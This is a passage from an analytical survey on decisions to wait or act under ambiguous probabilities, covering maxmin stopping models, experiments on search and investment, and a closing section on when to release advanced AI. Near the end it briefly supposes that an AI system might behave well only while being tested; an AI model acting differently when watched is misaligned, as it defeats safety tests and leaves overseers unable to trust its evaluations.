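In their numerical example, c is 0.01, σ is 1 and α is ⅛. The person refuses to learn once ε exceeds 0.0488. This is mild ambiguity. With ε = 0.05, a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth 0.494 in the worst case, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. (Epstein and Ji give 0.4875, which would follow from a bias twice as large.)

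When Z is positive, which points to red, the person's worst case is the prior most favourable to blue, so they expect Z to drift back. When Z is negative, the opposite holds. They therefore expect the evidence to stay inconclusive for a long time. They also need stronger evidence than a Bayesian would to give up the known urn, so looking briefly is unlikely to change their bet.

More ambiguity makes the person watch slightly longer, until it is high enough that they don't watch at all. In the example, the average time spent watching is about 0.6 for every ε below the cutoff of 0.0488, where it drops to zero. The value of being able to learn falls smoothly, from 0.0061 without ambiguity to 0.0011 at ε = 0.04 and zero at the cutoff. If the person watches, they always eventually bet on the unknown urn. They know that the bias is either α or −α, so a signal near zero is only noise and leaves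 their beliefs roughly where they started.

With ε = 0.05, the person's priors run from 0.475 to 0.525. Bayesians in this example watch the signal until the probability of one bias reaches about 0.55, so a Bayesian with any of these priors would watch it, but the maxmin person refuses. Epstein and Ji conclude that such a person may stop even when every Bayesian with a prior in the set would continue. But if all of those Bayesians would stop and choose the same action, the maxmin person does too. A statistician who tests robustness by checking whether each prior separately favours more data may therefore collect more than they would under the maxmin rule.

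Epstein and Ji present this contrast for a statistician testing whether a signal's drift is zero or positive. Suppose that the drift is 0 or 1, σ is 1, observing the signal costs 0.05 per unit of time, and a correct verdict is worth 1 more than a wrong one. A Bayesian accepts the positive drift once its probability reaches 0.865. If the prior probabilities of a positive drift range from 0.3 to 0.7, the maxmin statistician accepts it once the lowest posterior probability reaches 0.797. The highest is then 0.955, so the most confident Bayesians have already stopped. Epstein and Ji's formulas imply that, when both errors are equally costly, the most confident Bayesians always stop before the maxmin statistician does. The urn is therefore the better example of stopping when every Bayesian would continue.

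Refusing to watch the urn is questionable, because a simple plan avoids the ambiguity. The person watches until Z reaches 0.78 or −0.78 and then bets on the colour it favours. Because the plan treats the colours alike, it is worth 0.506 after costs whichever way the urn is biased, and so under every prior from 0.475 to 0.525. Betting on the known urn at once is worth 0.5. The plan looks worse only because of the distributions added to make the set rectangular.

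Epstein and Ji would answer that the person will not carry out the plan. When Z reaches 0.78, the lowest probability of a bias towards red is only 0.52. Under that prior the evidence is still too weak, so the person would want to keep watching. Epstein and Ji reject plans that a person will later abandon, and they see no reason to advise people to act strategically against their future selves. They accept that a surprise can justify a new plan, but a person who has foreseen every possible signal has not been surprised. This consistency leaves the person with an option that is worse than the symmetric plan under every prior the person started with.

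### Searching too long and stopping too soon

Auster and colleagues instead leave the set of priors as it is and ask what the biotech company does if it foresees its own change of mind. Like Huang and Yu, they treat the decision as a game between the company's present and future selves. They let each self control a vanishingly short period, which rules out equilibria in which the company stops only because it expects to stop a moment later anyway.

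With priors from 0.6 to 0.75, foresight does not change the company's behavior. The company would like to stop at 2.60 but cannot commit its later self to doing so, and searching until 3.30 is still far better than choosing at once. According to their main theorem, the company stops earlier only if its priors are far enough apart, as measured by the gap in log-odds between the highest and lowest prior. That gap is 0.69 here, and with these payoffs and costs it would have to exceed about 1.23.

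When priors range from 0.4 to 0.75, a gap of 1.50, the theorem implies that the company searches until time 0.80. From 0.80 to 1.19 it may abandon the drug at random, at a rate of a little over 0.2 per unit of time. If no breakthrough comes, it has about a 92% chance of getting through this period without abandoning the drug, and it then searches without pause until 3.30. A Bayesian with any prior in the range would search until at least 1.79, so the company may give up when every such Bayesian would continue.

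The company randomizes whether to stop in the period just before the worst case changes. Abandoning the drug risks throwing away a good one, but continuing risks a long and useless search, because the company knows it will later refuse to give up. By abandoning the drug with the right probability at each moment, the company makes its expected payoff the same whether or not the drug works, so neither case is worse than the other.

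Randomising helps only if the company thinks that the truth about the drug cannot depend on the outcome of its random choice. Auster and colleagues also solve the problem without randomisation, for equal payoffs like these. If ambiguity is large enough, the company then abandons the drug for certain at one state of belief, though it would search if its beliefs were slightly more or less favourable.

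A company that could commit to a deadline would do better. The table compares the two cases, using the same payoffs and costs. In the last row, the company considers every probability from 0 to 1.

| Range of priors | Best binding deadline | Worst-case value | When the company gives up if it cannot bind itself | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 2.60 | 0.796 | At 3.30 | 0.788 |
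| 0.4 to 0.75 | 2.10 | 0.790 | 8% chance between 0.80 and 1.19, otherwise at 3.30 | 0.750 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.10 | 0.790 | At random, at a constant rate of 0.32 | 0.684 |

A deadline is worth more when there is more ambiguity. A company that knows nothing about the drug's chances gets 0.790 with a deadline of 2.10, whether or not the drug works, and 0.684 without one. Under prior-by-prior updating, a range of probabilities from 0 to 1 doesn't change until a breakthrough comes, so repeated failure never convinces this company that the drug is hopeless.

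Even so, the company is willing to search. For Miao and Wang's investor, total ignorance made waiting worthless, because in the worst case nothing good would ever turn up. The biotech company doesn't know whether the drug works, but it knows how quickly it would find out if the drug did work. So even without a binding deadline, searching is worthwhile in the worst case if it costs less than 0.25 per unit of time. At a higher cost, a company this ignorant randomly chooses whether to develop or abandon the drug, which guarantees it 0.5.

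Auster and colleagues conclude that more ambiguity lengthens the average search when the drug is unlikely to work and can shorten it when the drug is likely to work. Ambiguity therefore makes the search less responsive to the true odds. A Bayesian who knows that the drug has a 10% chance of working does not search at all, but the totally ignorant company searches for 2.92 units of time on average. When the chance is 75%, the Bayesian searches for 1.55 units on average and the ignorant company for 1.36.

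Second, under some conditions on costs and payoffs, a larger set of priors makes the first date on which the company might give up earlier and the last date later. An outsider could see both rash decisions and endless dithering in the same company. Auster and colleagues compare the dithering to the sunk cost fallacy, since the company keeps paying for a search that has failed so far. But the company continues because it cannot rule out that the drug works, not because of what it has already spent.

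A company stops too early only if it foresees that it will change its plans. A naive company, which always follows its current best plan and never expects to change it, errs only by searching too long. Both kinds of company have the same final stopping date. The pattern also holds when evidence accumulates gradually, as in Epstein and Ji's model. Near its stopping points, the company still searches for longer than it would earlier have wanted, and when ambiguity is large and the cost is low, it again stops at random in the middle.

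Solutions of this kind depend on the definition of equilibrium between selves. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) proposes a definition for preferences of any form, in continuous or discrete time. The definition yields a single solution if a self always waits when indifferent between stopping now and following the best later plan. No such definition is yet generally accepted.

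### Can free evidence do harm?

So far, information has had a cost. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian should never turn down free evidence. Evidence lets a person choose the best action for each piece of news, instead of a single action for all possible states of affairs. Their expected payoff therefore can't be lower than it would be without the evidence, and it is higher whenever the news might change their choice. For a Bayesian, free information can only add to the case for waiting.

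Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the theorem fails for some people with imprecise probabilities. In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

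Before the coin lands, the chance of black is exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. If the person then learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black may be anything from 0 to 1, since either urn may hold no black marbles or all ten. Either result turns a precise probability into a wide range, which philosophers call dilation. The bet is then worth anything from −1 to 3, so a person following the maxmin rule declines it and gets nothing. A person who foresees this would pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn it is.

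The same thing could happen to an investor. Suppose a firm knows that exactly half of the plants of one type succeed. It will soon learn which of two new processes its plant would use, but it has no idea how the successes divide between them. If success gains 3 and failure loses 1, building today is worth 1. Waiting for the news is worth nothing to an ambiguity-averse firm, because it will not dare to build afterwards, so it would hurry to build before the news arrived.

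As with Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn, someone who could commit to the bet in advance would not mind hearing the news. A rectangular set also removes the wish to avoid the news, but it has to allow for few black marbles in both X and Y, so the chance of black ranges from 0 to 1 even before the coin lands. The person therefore declines the bet from the start, although they know half the marbles are black.

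Bradley and Steele argue that three claims cannot all be true: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that imprecise beliefs can be rational, and that every plausible rule for acting on such beliefs approves of paying to avoid free evidence. In response, they favour a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless another is better under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, the person may take or decline the bet after hearing the news. Bradley and Steele prove that a person following the rule may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. They add that, according to earlier work, no other rule for imprecise beliefs does better.

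The permissive rule avoids that problem by ruling out fewer choices. In the factory example with the customer's contract, it allows both building now and waiting, so the firm can't use it to decide when to invest.

Some recent work looks for conditions under which information keeps its value even for a cautious decision maker. In *Prior-Free Blackwell*, a 2025 paper on ranking experiments, a maxmin decision maker sees the whole distribution of an experiment's results instead of a single result, and rules out priors that do not fit. Removing priors cannot reduce the lowest value over the set, so free evidence of this kind cannot hurt the decision maker.

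*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for decision makers who update a set of priors and then plan for the worst case. When their problem can be restated as an ordinary Bayesian one about the quantities that data reveal, a more informative experiment is always at least as valuable, just as it is for a Bayesian.

These results don't cover cases where the quality of the evidence is itself in doubt. The biotech company knew how quickly a good drug would be recognised. Suppose instead that a firm relies on an adviser whose reports are independent and each correct with a probability anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The firm initially gives a project an even chance of success, and the adviser then delivers ten favourable reports in a row. If each report is 90% likely to be right, success is nearly certain. If the adviser is only guessing, the chance is still one half. A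 guesser would produce ten favourable reports only about once in a thousand times, but prior-by-prior updating never rules out a distribution for predicting badly, so the firm must still consider both probabilities possible.

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that best explain the data, but it can be too drastic. Auster and colleagues point out that in the breakthrough model, it would leave the company with only its lowest prior after the first instant without a breakthrough. They mention intermediate rules but do not work out what those rules imply for the search.

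*Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a decision maker who wants a guarantee against an opponent that may supply uninformative data, and who may therefore never learn the truth, however much data they collect. The paper also reviews two other recent models of learning from signals of unknown precision. The decision maker eventually learns everything in the model by Frick and co-authors, but not in the one by Reshidi and co-authors. Whether waiting makes sense for the firm with the doubtful adviser depends on whether the firm would eventually learn. If it updates prior by prior and will invest only when the lowest probability of success exceeds one half, it will never invest, no matter how many favourable reports it receives.

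## What people and firms do when probabilities are unknown

The maxmin rule predicts that ambiguity makes people act sooner when acting ends the ambiguity, as when a worker accepts a known wage, and later when acting begins it, as when a firm builds a plant. Economists have tested both predictions in the laboratory. They have also tested the first on executives' stock options and tested related claims on the market value of firms. The results are mixed. These studies describe how people behave and do not show how anyone ought to decide.

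### Searching through unknown offers

In *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity* (2015), Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki tested Nishimura and Ozaki's job-search model on 44 students at Osaka University. In each game, a computer drew a number of points between 1 and 3,000. The student could accept the points, which ended the game, or permanently reject them and see another draw, up to 20 draws. In some games the students knew that every number was equally likely. In others they knew only the range, and the experimenters told them that the distribution might change from one round to the next, so they could learn nothing from earlier draws. In fact the computer used the same distribution throughout.

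The students searched for 6.81 rounds on average when they knew the distribution and 5.63 when they did not. Nishimura and Ozaki predict a difference in this direction. But when Asano and colleagues compare games played by the same student and control for the points won in the previous game, the difference falls to 0.83 rounds and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Even when the students knew the distribution, they stopped earlier on average than a risk-neutral person with the same knowledge, who would search for 8.1 rounds on average and should turn down anything below about 2,750 in the first round.

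The length of a search depends partly on luck, so the experimenters also asked the students to list in advance the lowest number they would accept in each of the 20 rounds. These reservation points averaged 2,179 with a known distribution and 2,180 with an unknown one, so ambiguity had no effect. An effect appeared only when Asano and colleagues dropped lists that contradicted the student's own choices in the ordinary games, which left 16 of 44 lists for the known distribution and 20 of 44 for the unknown one. Among these, ambiguity lowered the average reservation point by 165, or by 54 after adjusting for differences between students.

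The figure of 54 rests on at most 16 students, because comparing a student's own two lists requires both to be consistent. The figure is also small. A risk-neutral searcher who followed the maxmin rule with ε = 0.1 would lower the average reservation point by about 55, and one who thought every distribution possible would accept the first offer. The main weakness is that most of the students' lists did not match what they did. Many of these students may have misunderstood the task, and the result depends on leaving them out.

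### Waiting for an opportunity that may vanish

Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, found the opposite in another setting where acting ends the ambiguity. Their subjects were 76 students at Tilburg University. In each round, a student could pay €10 for a project whose value started at €9.80 and grew by about 3% a second. A student who invested earned the project's current value minus the €10 cost. The opportunity could vanish at any moment, leaving a student who had not yet invested with nothing.

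The chance that the opportunity would disappear was either 5% or 10% a second and stayed the same for the whole round. The longer the opportunity survived, the more likely it was that the student faced the lower rate. Each student played 30 rounds under one set of conditions, and the experimenters paid for one round chosen at random.

The table shows the project value at which students invested. The predictions come from Della Seta and colleagues' formula for a moderately risk-averse person who uses the maxmin rule when the odds are unknown.

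| Possible rates of vanishing, per second | Chance of the higher rate | Predicted value | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 10% | One half | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 4% or 11% (more risk) | One half | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| 5% or 10% (mild ambiguity) | Between 20% and 80% | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| 5% or 10% (full ambiguity) | Unknown | 12.2 | 15.1 |

(Della Seta and colleagues report predictions of 13.94 and 15.68 for the first two rows. They get these by adjusting the speed of learning for risk aversion, although risk aversion does not change how fast evidence arrives.)

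More risk made the students wait longer, as the standard theory predicts. When the rates are further apart, survival is stronger evidence that the rate is low, so students learn more by waiting. Full ambiguity also made them wait longer, although it should have made ambiguity-averse students wait less. The difference from the first group is statistically significant. Mild ambiguity made no clear difference.

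By the same formula, the students under full ambiguity behaved as if they began each round about 88% sure that the rate was the lower one. Students who knew that the odds were even behaved as if they put that chance at 51%. The first group therefore looks optimistic, not merely indifferent to ambiguity.

Della Seta and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that each student in Tilburg saw only one version of the game, whereas every student in Osaka played both. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky had found in 1995 that people place a lower value on an ambiguous bet when they can compare it with a bet at known odds, but not when they see it alone. The other explanation is that people with vague initial beliefs overreact to news. In the Tilburg game, the only news before the end is that the opportunity is still there, which is good news. Overreacting to it would make even an ambiguity-averse student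 wait too long. The Osaka students had been told that there was nothing to learn.

The data cannot distinguish these explanations because the experimenters did not separately measure each student's attitude to ambiguity. The averages are also hard to measure, because in 40% to 54% of rounds, depending on the group, the opportunity vanished before the student invested. Those rounds show only that the student would have waited at least that long. Della Seta and colleagues use a standard statistical correction for this, which barely changes the ranking of the groups but does change the exact averages.

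### Buying an uncertain stream of income

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Viefers, 2012) reports the laboratory experiment that most closely resembles building a factory. Subjects could stop waiting in return for a claim on all the later values of a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step. Only one of the two groups knew the odds of each step. Investing therefore exposed the other group to ambiguity, as in Nishimura and Ozaki's investment model, and that group waited for a higher profit before investing. *When It's Worth the Wait* (Viefers, 2013), a summary for the German research institute DIW Berlin, concludes that people react cautiously to even slight uncertainty.

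The later investment is consistent with ambiguity aversion, but subjects may simply have overestimated the risk. Someone told little about a random walk may imagine that it swings more widely than it does. Greater risk also raises the investment threshold, so this person would wait longer even without disliking ambiguity. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ask subjects what range of outcomes they expected.

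### Do people use the chance to learn?

Whether people see the value of learning is a separate question from whether they dislike ambiguity.

Suppose that you may bet twice on the colour of a ball drawn from the same urn, with the first ball put back before the second draw. If you know that half the balls are red, you win each bet with a chance of one half. If you do not know the share of red balls, you can toss a coin to choose your first colour and then bet on whichever colour came up. When the share of red is p, the second bet wins with chance

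p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below one half. It is 0.58 if p is 0.3 or 0.7. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good as the known one whatever it contains, and even a maxmin decision maker has no reason to avoid it. Stefan Trautmann and Richard Zeckhauser found in experiments of this type that many people choose the known odds all the same and neglect the chance to learn. Ambiguity aversion alone cannot explain that choice. These people seem not to notice what the first draw will tell them.

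This finding is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people delay in order to learn. Managers may put off a decision because they dislike not knowing the odds, yet still fail to run the trial that would reveal them.

Georgalos and Hey (2019), in *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, designed an experiment on Epstein and Ji's urn problem, in which subjects decide whether to pay for a signal before they bet. The experiment is directly relevant to the claim that a sufficiently ambiguity-averse person should refuse to pay for the signal.

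Theories of learning under ambiguity also differ over whether people foresee their own changes of mind. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* reports an experiment that sorts subjects into four types. Myopic people don't foresee that they will revise their plan, resolute people stick to their original plan, and sophisticated people foresee the revision and allow for it. The fourth type maximises expected utility and has no conflict between plan and later choice. When the choices were hypothetical, the share of myopic subjects rose slightly, and most subjects treated ambiguity much like ordinary risk. A survey that asks managers about an imaginary project may therefore understate how much ambiguity affects their decisions when money is at stake.

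### When executives cash in their stock options

An employee stock option is the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An executive who exercises the option and sells the shares gets a known sum and no longer depends on the future share price. In such a case, according to Miao and Wang, risk should delay exercise and ambiguity should hasten it.

Izhakian and Yermack (2014), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, tested both predictions on 63,244 exercises by 19,192 employees at 3,006 American firms, using records from 1996 to 2013. They calculated the share of an award that an employee exercised in each month when the employee could have exercised a profitable option. The average share was 2.54% across more than 2.1 million monthly observations.

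To measure ambiguity, Izhakian and Yermack recorded each stock's price every five minutes, which gives 78 returns a day. They used the mean and variance of each day's returns to calculate the probability of a loss, meaning a return below the risk-free interest rate, assuming returns are normally distributed. A stock's ambiguity for a month is the standard deviation of that month's 20 to 22 daily probabilities. The idea is that investors cannot be sure of the odds if the odds keep changing. Izhakian and Yermack then forecast each stock's ambiguity and volatility from past values, since an executive has to decide based on what they expect.

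An increase of one standard deviation in expected volatility lowered the monthly exercise rate by about 0.18 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in expected ambiguity raised it only slightly, by about 0.07 points, from 2.54% to 2.61%. Both effects have the predicted sign and persist when the sample includes only chief executives. The correlation between the two measures is only 0.19, so the ambiguity measure is not just a proxy for volatility.

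The measure may also pick up something other than ambiguity. Suppose a stock's five-minute returns always come from the same known distribution, with an average of zero. The average of a day's 78 returns will still vary by chance, and the calculated probability of a loss will vary with it, by about 4.5 percentage points. The measure would therefore be above zero even though there is no ambiguity. It would also depend on how the stock trades within the day. It would be higher if the price tended to keep moving in one direction and lower if it tended to reverse, although an investor could know the odds exactly in both cases.

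Two other explanations do not involve ambiguity aversion. Many companies let executives trade only in the weeks after an earnings announcement. Announcements can also push a price steadily up or down for a day, which raises measured ambiguity. Trading and measured ambiguity could therefore rise together each quarter. Izhakian and Yermack allow for differences between people, firms and years, but this does not remove a pattern that repeats within each year. Executives may also know something the market does not, and cash in when they expect bad news.

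Risk aversion is even harder to rule out. Executives usually cannot sell their options, and much of their wealth depends on one company, so they have a reason to exercise early and diversify. Because this motive works against the value of waiting, the six earlier studies that Izhakian and Yermack review disagree about whether volatility leads to earlier or later exercise. If the ambiguity measure captures risk that daily volatility misses, an ordinary risk-averse executive would respond to it just as an ambiguity-averse one would. Izhakian and Yermack themselves describe ambiguity as having its effect through risk aversion.

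### Growth options and new investment

A firm's growth options are its opportunities to expand later, for example by entering a new market or developing a product it has researched. In *Ambiguity, managerial ability, and growth options*, Driouchi, Chen and colleagues studied US-listed firms from 1983 to 2013. Their measures of growth options include one based on the firm's market value and another based on its capital spending relative to its fixed assets. They measured ambiguity with two scores, one based on market data, which reflects investors' views, and one based on the wording of the firm's annual report, which reflects managers' views.

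Growth options were worth less at firms with more ambiguity, but the difference was smaller at firms with more able managers. Driouchi and colleagues also cite work by Katrin Hussinger and Sebastian Pacher on 382 manufacturing companies, which had lower market values when analysts' forecasts disagreed more.

New projects usually expose a firm to ambiguity, so these firms resemble Nishimura and Ozaki's factory owner more than an executive with an option to cash in. But the market-value results cannot show whether ambiguity delays investment, because models in which it delays investment and models in which it hastens investment both predict a lower value. The capital-spending results bear more directly on timing, but spending would be lower both if firms were postponing projects and if they had fewer projects worth undertaking. Driouchi and colleagues use statistical methods meant to deal with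 reverse causation and omitted factors. Those methods can support the claim that ambiguity affects growth options, but they cannot establish delay from a measure of value.

*Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Heal, Flammer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether to invest rather than when. It compares an ambiguous project with a risky one that has the same possible chances of success, but with known odds for each. Under quite general conditions, investors who dislike ambiguity would accept some projects in the risky version but not in the ambiguous one, and never the other way round. The paper illustrates this with green finance, where future policy is often unclear. The result is a theorem that field researchers can test, and is not itself evidence that firms behave this way.

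### Ambiguity aversion and its rivals

The laboratory studies control for risk aversion better than the field studies do. In Osaka each student faced both known and unknown odds, while in Tilburg different students faced each. Risk aversion alone gives no reason for behavior to differ between the two conditions, as long as the students expect the same outcomes on average and the Tilburg groups are alike. It can explain why people stop early in general, but not so easily why the Osaka students stopped earlier, and the Tilburg students later, when they did not know the odds.

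Impatience is also unlikely to explain those differences. A typical round in Tilburg took less than 30 seconds, and the points in Osaka kept their value from round to round. Students may have been bored, but they could have been bored when the odds were known too. Outside the laboratory, delays are longer and people often do not know how long they will last. Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2023) studied choices between rewards with known and unknown waiting times and found that attitudes to an unknown wait are distinct from attitudes to delay itself. People do not generally dislike an unknown wait, and the effect of not knowing depends on the length of the delay and the size of the reward.

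People may also care whether they learn an outcome gradually. *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity* (Zarate-Pina, 2021) reports an online experiment in which most students disliked learning the outcome of a lottery bit by bit when they knew the odds. When they did not know the odds and were unlikely to win, most preferred to learn it gradually. Waiting in the Tilburg game also reveals the truth gradually, so some students may have waited partly because they liked watching the evidence come in. None of the investment models allows for this preference.

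Misunderstanding of the task by participants remains the most serious rival explanation for the laboratory results. The Osaka result appears only after more than half the lists are removed, and people who overlook the value of a free draw from an urn may overlook many other things in a 20-round game.

An experimenter could test ambiguity aversion more sharply by giving the same people the two-period factory with and without the customer's contract, first with known odds and then with unknown ones. Ambiguity aversion predicts opposite changes in timing in the two versions. Impatience would push people towards building in both, and there is no reason to expect confusion to produce the reversal. Viefers's subjects waited longer and the consistent students in Osaka accepted less. Together these results fit the predicted pattern, but they come from different people playing different games, and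 the results from the students in Tilburg do not fit it.

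## Delaying advanced AI when its risks have no precise probability

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both put off training new models because of safety concerns. Nobody has statistics on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and a developer may be unable to take back a powerful system after releasing it. Deciding whether to proceed therefore resembles irreversible investment under ambiguity. It differs from building a factory in that competitors may cause the same catastrophe while the developer waits.

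### How far estimates of the danger differ

Median forecasts of human extinction from advanced AI are often around 5%, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper about states competing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The paper uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, which includes both extinction and outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

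Some of this spread arises because the 5% and the 15% refer to different events. Amodei's estimate assumes that developers and governments choose well, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could still give different figures if they expect people to behave differently.

A set of priors belongs to one decision maker, so it is different from disagreement between experts, even when that disagreement is real. The experts' figures are evidence about the risk, and the decision maker has to judge how far to trust them. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 6%. A Bayesian who trusts them equally uses 4%, while someone who finds only the first convincing uses 2%. An ambiguity-averse person may treat the whole range from 2% to 6% as possible, or a wider one, since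 both experts may have made the same mistake.

### Economic models of when to adopt or release AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast society should adopt a technology such as generative AI while it is still learning about the risks. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically speed up over time. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because a more productive technology does more harm when it goes wrong. The threshold for damages in their *Online Appendix* (2024) depends on a single belief about the risk, μ(t), so they model society as Bayesian.

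Society can learn about a technology by studying it before adoption or by using it. If some harms appear only in use, a complete ban also stops people from learning about them, which is a reason to adopt the technology on a small scale at first. This works only if a small trial can't cause the catastrophe it is meant to reveal.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about companies adopting AI. If future technical progress becomes riskier but its average stays the same, waiting and running a pilot both become more valuable, while the value of full deployment does not change. Greater risk can therefore lead a company to experiment more rather than do nothing. The model assumes a single known probability distribution.

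Charles Jones (2024) studies how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. Jones treats the annual risk as a single number. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction over forty years is 33%. If the annual risk could be anything from 0.5% to 2%, the forty-year risk would lie between 18% and 55%, and a planner following the maxmin rule would use 55%.

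In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) explains why AI companies alternate between long quiet periods, small updates and occasional major releases. A company can pay for a cheap, reversible "patch" or a more expensive, less reversible "pivot". It also chooses how often to publish information about performance and safety, which the public uses to update a single Bayesian belief. The model covers the company's reputation and profits but not catastrophe.

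None of these models uses a set of priors. Economists have studied pollution policy when nobody knows which model of a catastrophe is right, but no well-known study seems to apply ambiguity aversion to the timing of AI. Any conclusion about how ambiguity aversion affects that timing is therefore an inference from models of other decisions.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, he estimates, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone lengthens their lives on average if

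(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. A simplified version of his timing model shows what this involves. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe starts at P₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate s. Launching after t years gives an average remaining life of

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40)(1 − P₀e^(−st)) × 1,400.

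The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it goes well. The average is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

34/(35 + 1,400s),

or at once if it is already lower.

Bostrom finds that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.5 years, when the risk reaches 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save. He also finds that very fast progress on safety shortens the best delay, since the risk soon becomes low.

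Under the maxmin rule, the effect of ambiguity depends on which number is unknown. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year but could start anywhere from 20% to 80%. A Bayesian planner whose average estimate of the starting risk is 50% waits 9.5 years. The maxmin planner assumes a starting risk of 80% and waits 14.2 years.

Now suppose everyone agrees that the risk starts at 50%, but it could fall by anywhere from 1% to 10% a year. Launching immediately gives an average of 700 years whatever the rate. Waiting 9.5 years gives 899 at the fast rate and 611 at the slow one. A Bayesian who thought the two rates equally likely would prefer this delay to an immediate launch, since it averages 755 years. The maxmin planner launches immediately, because any delay lowers the average at the slow rate.

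In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration that he thinks Bostrom mostly favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's result depends on leaving out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be best when those generations count. Replying to comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that, all things considered, he would not endorse the narrower view that excludes them.

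### Releasing a model now or after a test

The decision about a single model is simpler. Suppose a laboratory has built a system that gains 1 if it is safe and loses 20 if it is not. It is unsafe with chance p. Releasing it now is worth

(1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p.

If the laboratory waits one period, a test will show whether the system is unsafe, and the laboratory will release it only if it is safe. Waiting multiplies the gain by 0.9. It also carries a chance q that somebody else causes the same loss of 20 in the meantime, a danger that releasing now would remove. Waiting is then worth

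(1 − q) × 0.9 × (1 − p) − 20q.

These figures are invented to show how the comparison works. The table uses the maxmin rule, so if a probability could be anything up to some limit, the worst case is that limit.

| Chance p that the system is unsafe | Chance q that others cause the loss | Release now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | 0 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
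| 0.02 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.03 | −0.26 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Doubt about the laboratory's own system makes waiting much more attractive, because the test protects the laboratory from an unsafe system only if it waits. Doubt about others leads it to release at once. When p is 0.02, waiting and releasing are equally attractive at a q of about 0.014. Ambiguity about a factory's profits differs in the same way from ambiguity about the cost of keeping a failing firm open.

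A Bayesian who averages 2% and 6% also waits, since at 4% releasing now is worth 0.16 and waiting is worth 0.86. If no test is possible, the Bayesian releases the system but the maxmin laboratory never does, so the two rules disagree, as they do for the trial-run project.

The comparison also changes if the laboratory can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add restrictions, much like Buhai's patches. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall the copies. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm it has already done.

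### How good the test has to be

A real test may miss some unsafe systems. Suppose it never fails a safe system but catches only a share d of the unsafe ones. If nobody else can cause a loss, waiting and releasing the system after a pass is worth

0.9 × [(1 − p) − 20p(1 − d)].

If p is 0.02, the test needs to catch only about 16% of unsafe systems to justify the delay. The table also shows the level of danger from others at which the laboratory would stop waiting.

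| Unsafe systems caught | Waiting, p = 0.02 and q = 0 | Highest q at which it waits | Waiting, p up to 0.06 and q = 0 | Highest q at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 1.4% | 0.85 | 5.3% |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.6% | 0.31 | 2.8% |
| None | 0.52 | Never waits | 0 | 1.3% |

In the last row, a laboratory that fears a p of 0.06 gets nothing by waiting because it never releases the system. It still prefers waiting to releasing now as long as q is below 1.3%.

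The quality of the test may also be ambiguous, for example if a system could behave well only while being tested. Suppose the test could catch any share of unsafe systems, from none to all. With p at 0.02, waiting is worth 0.52 in the worst case and releasing at once is worth 0.58, so the maxmin laboratory releases without testing. A Bayesian who expects the test to catch half of unsafe systems would wait. If p may also be as high as 0.06, the maxmin laboratory never releases the system. Doubt about the test can therefore lead to immediate release or permanent delay, depending on how high p might be.

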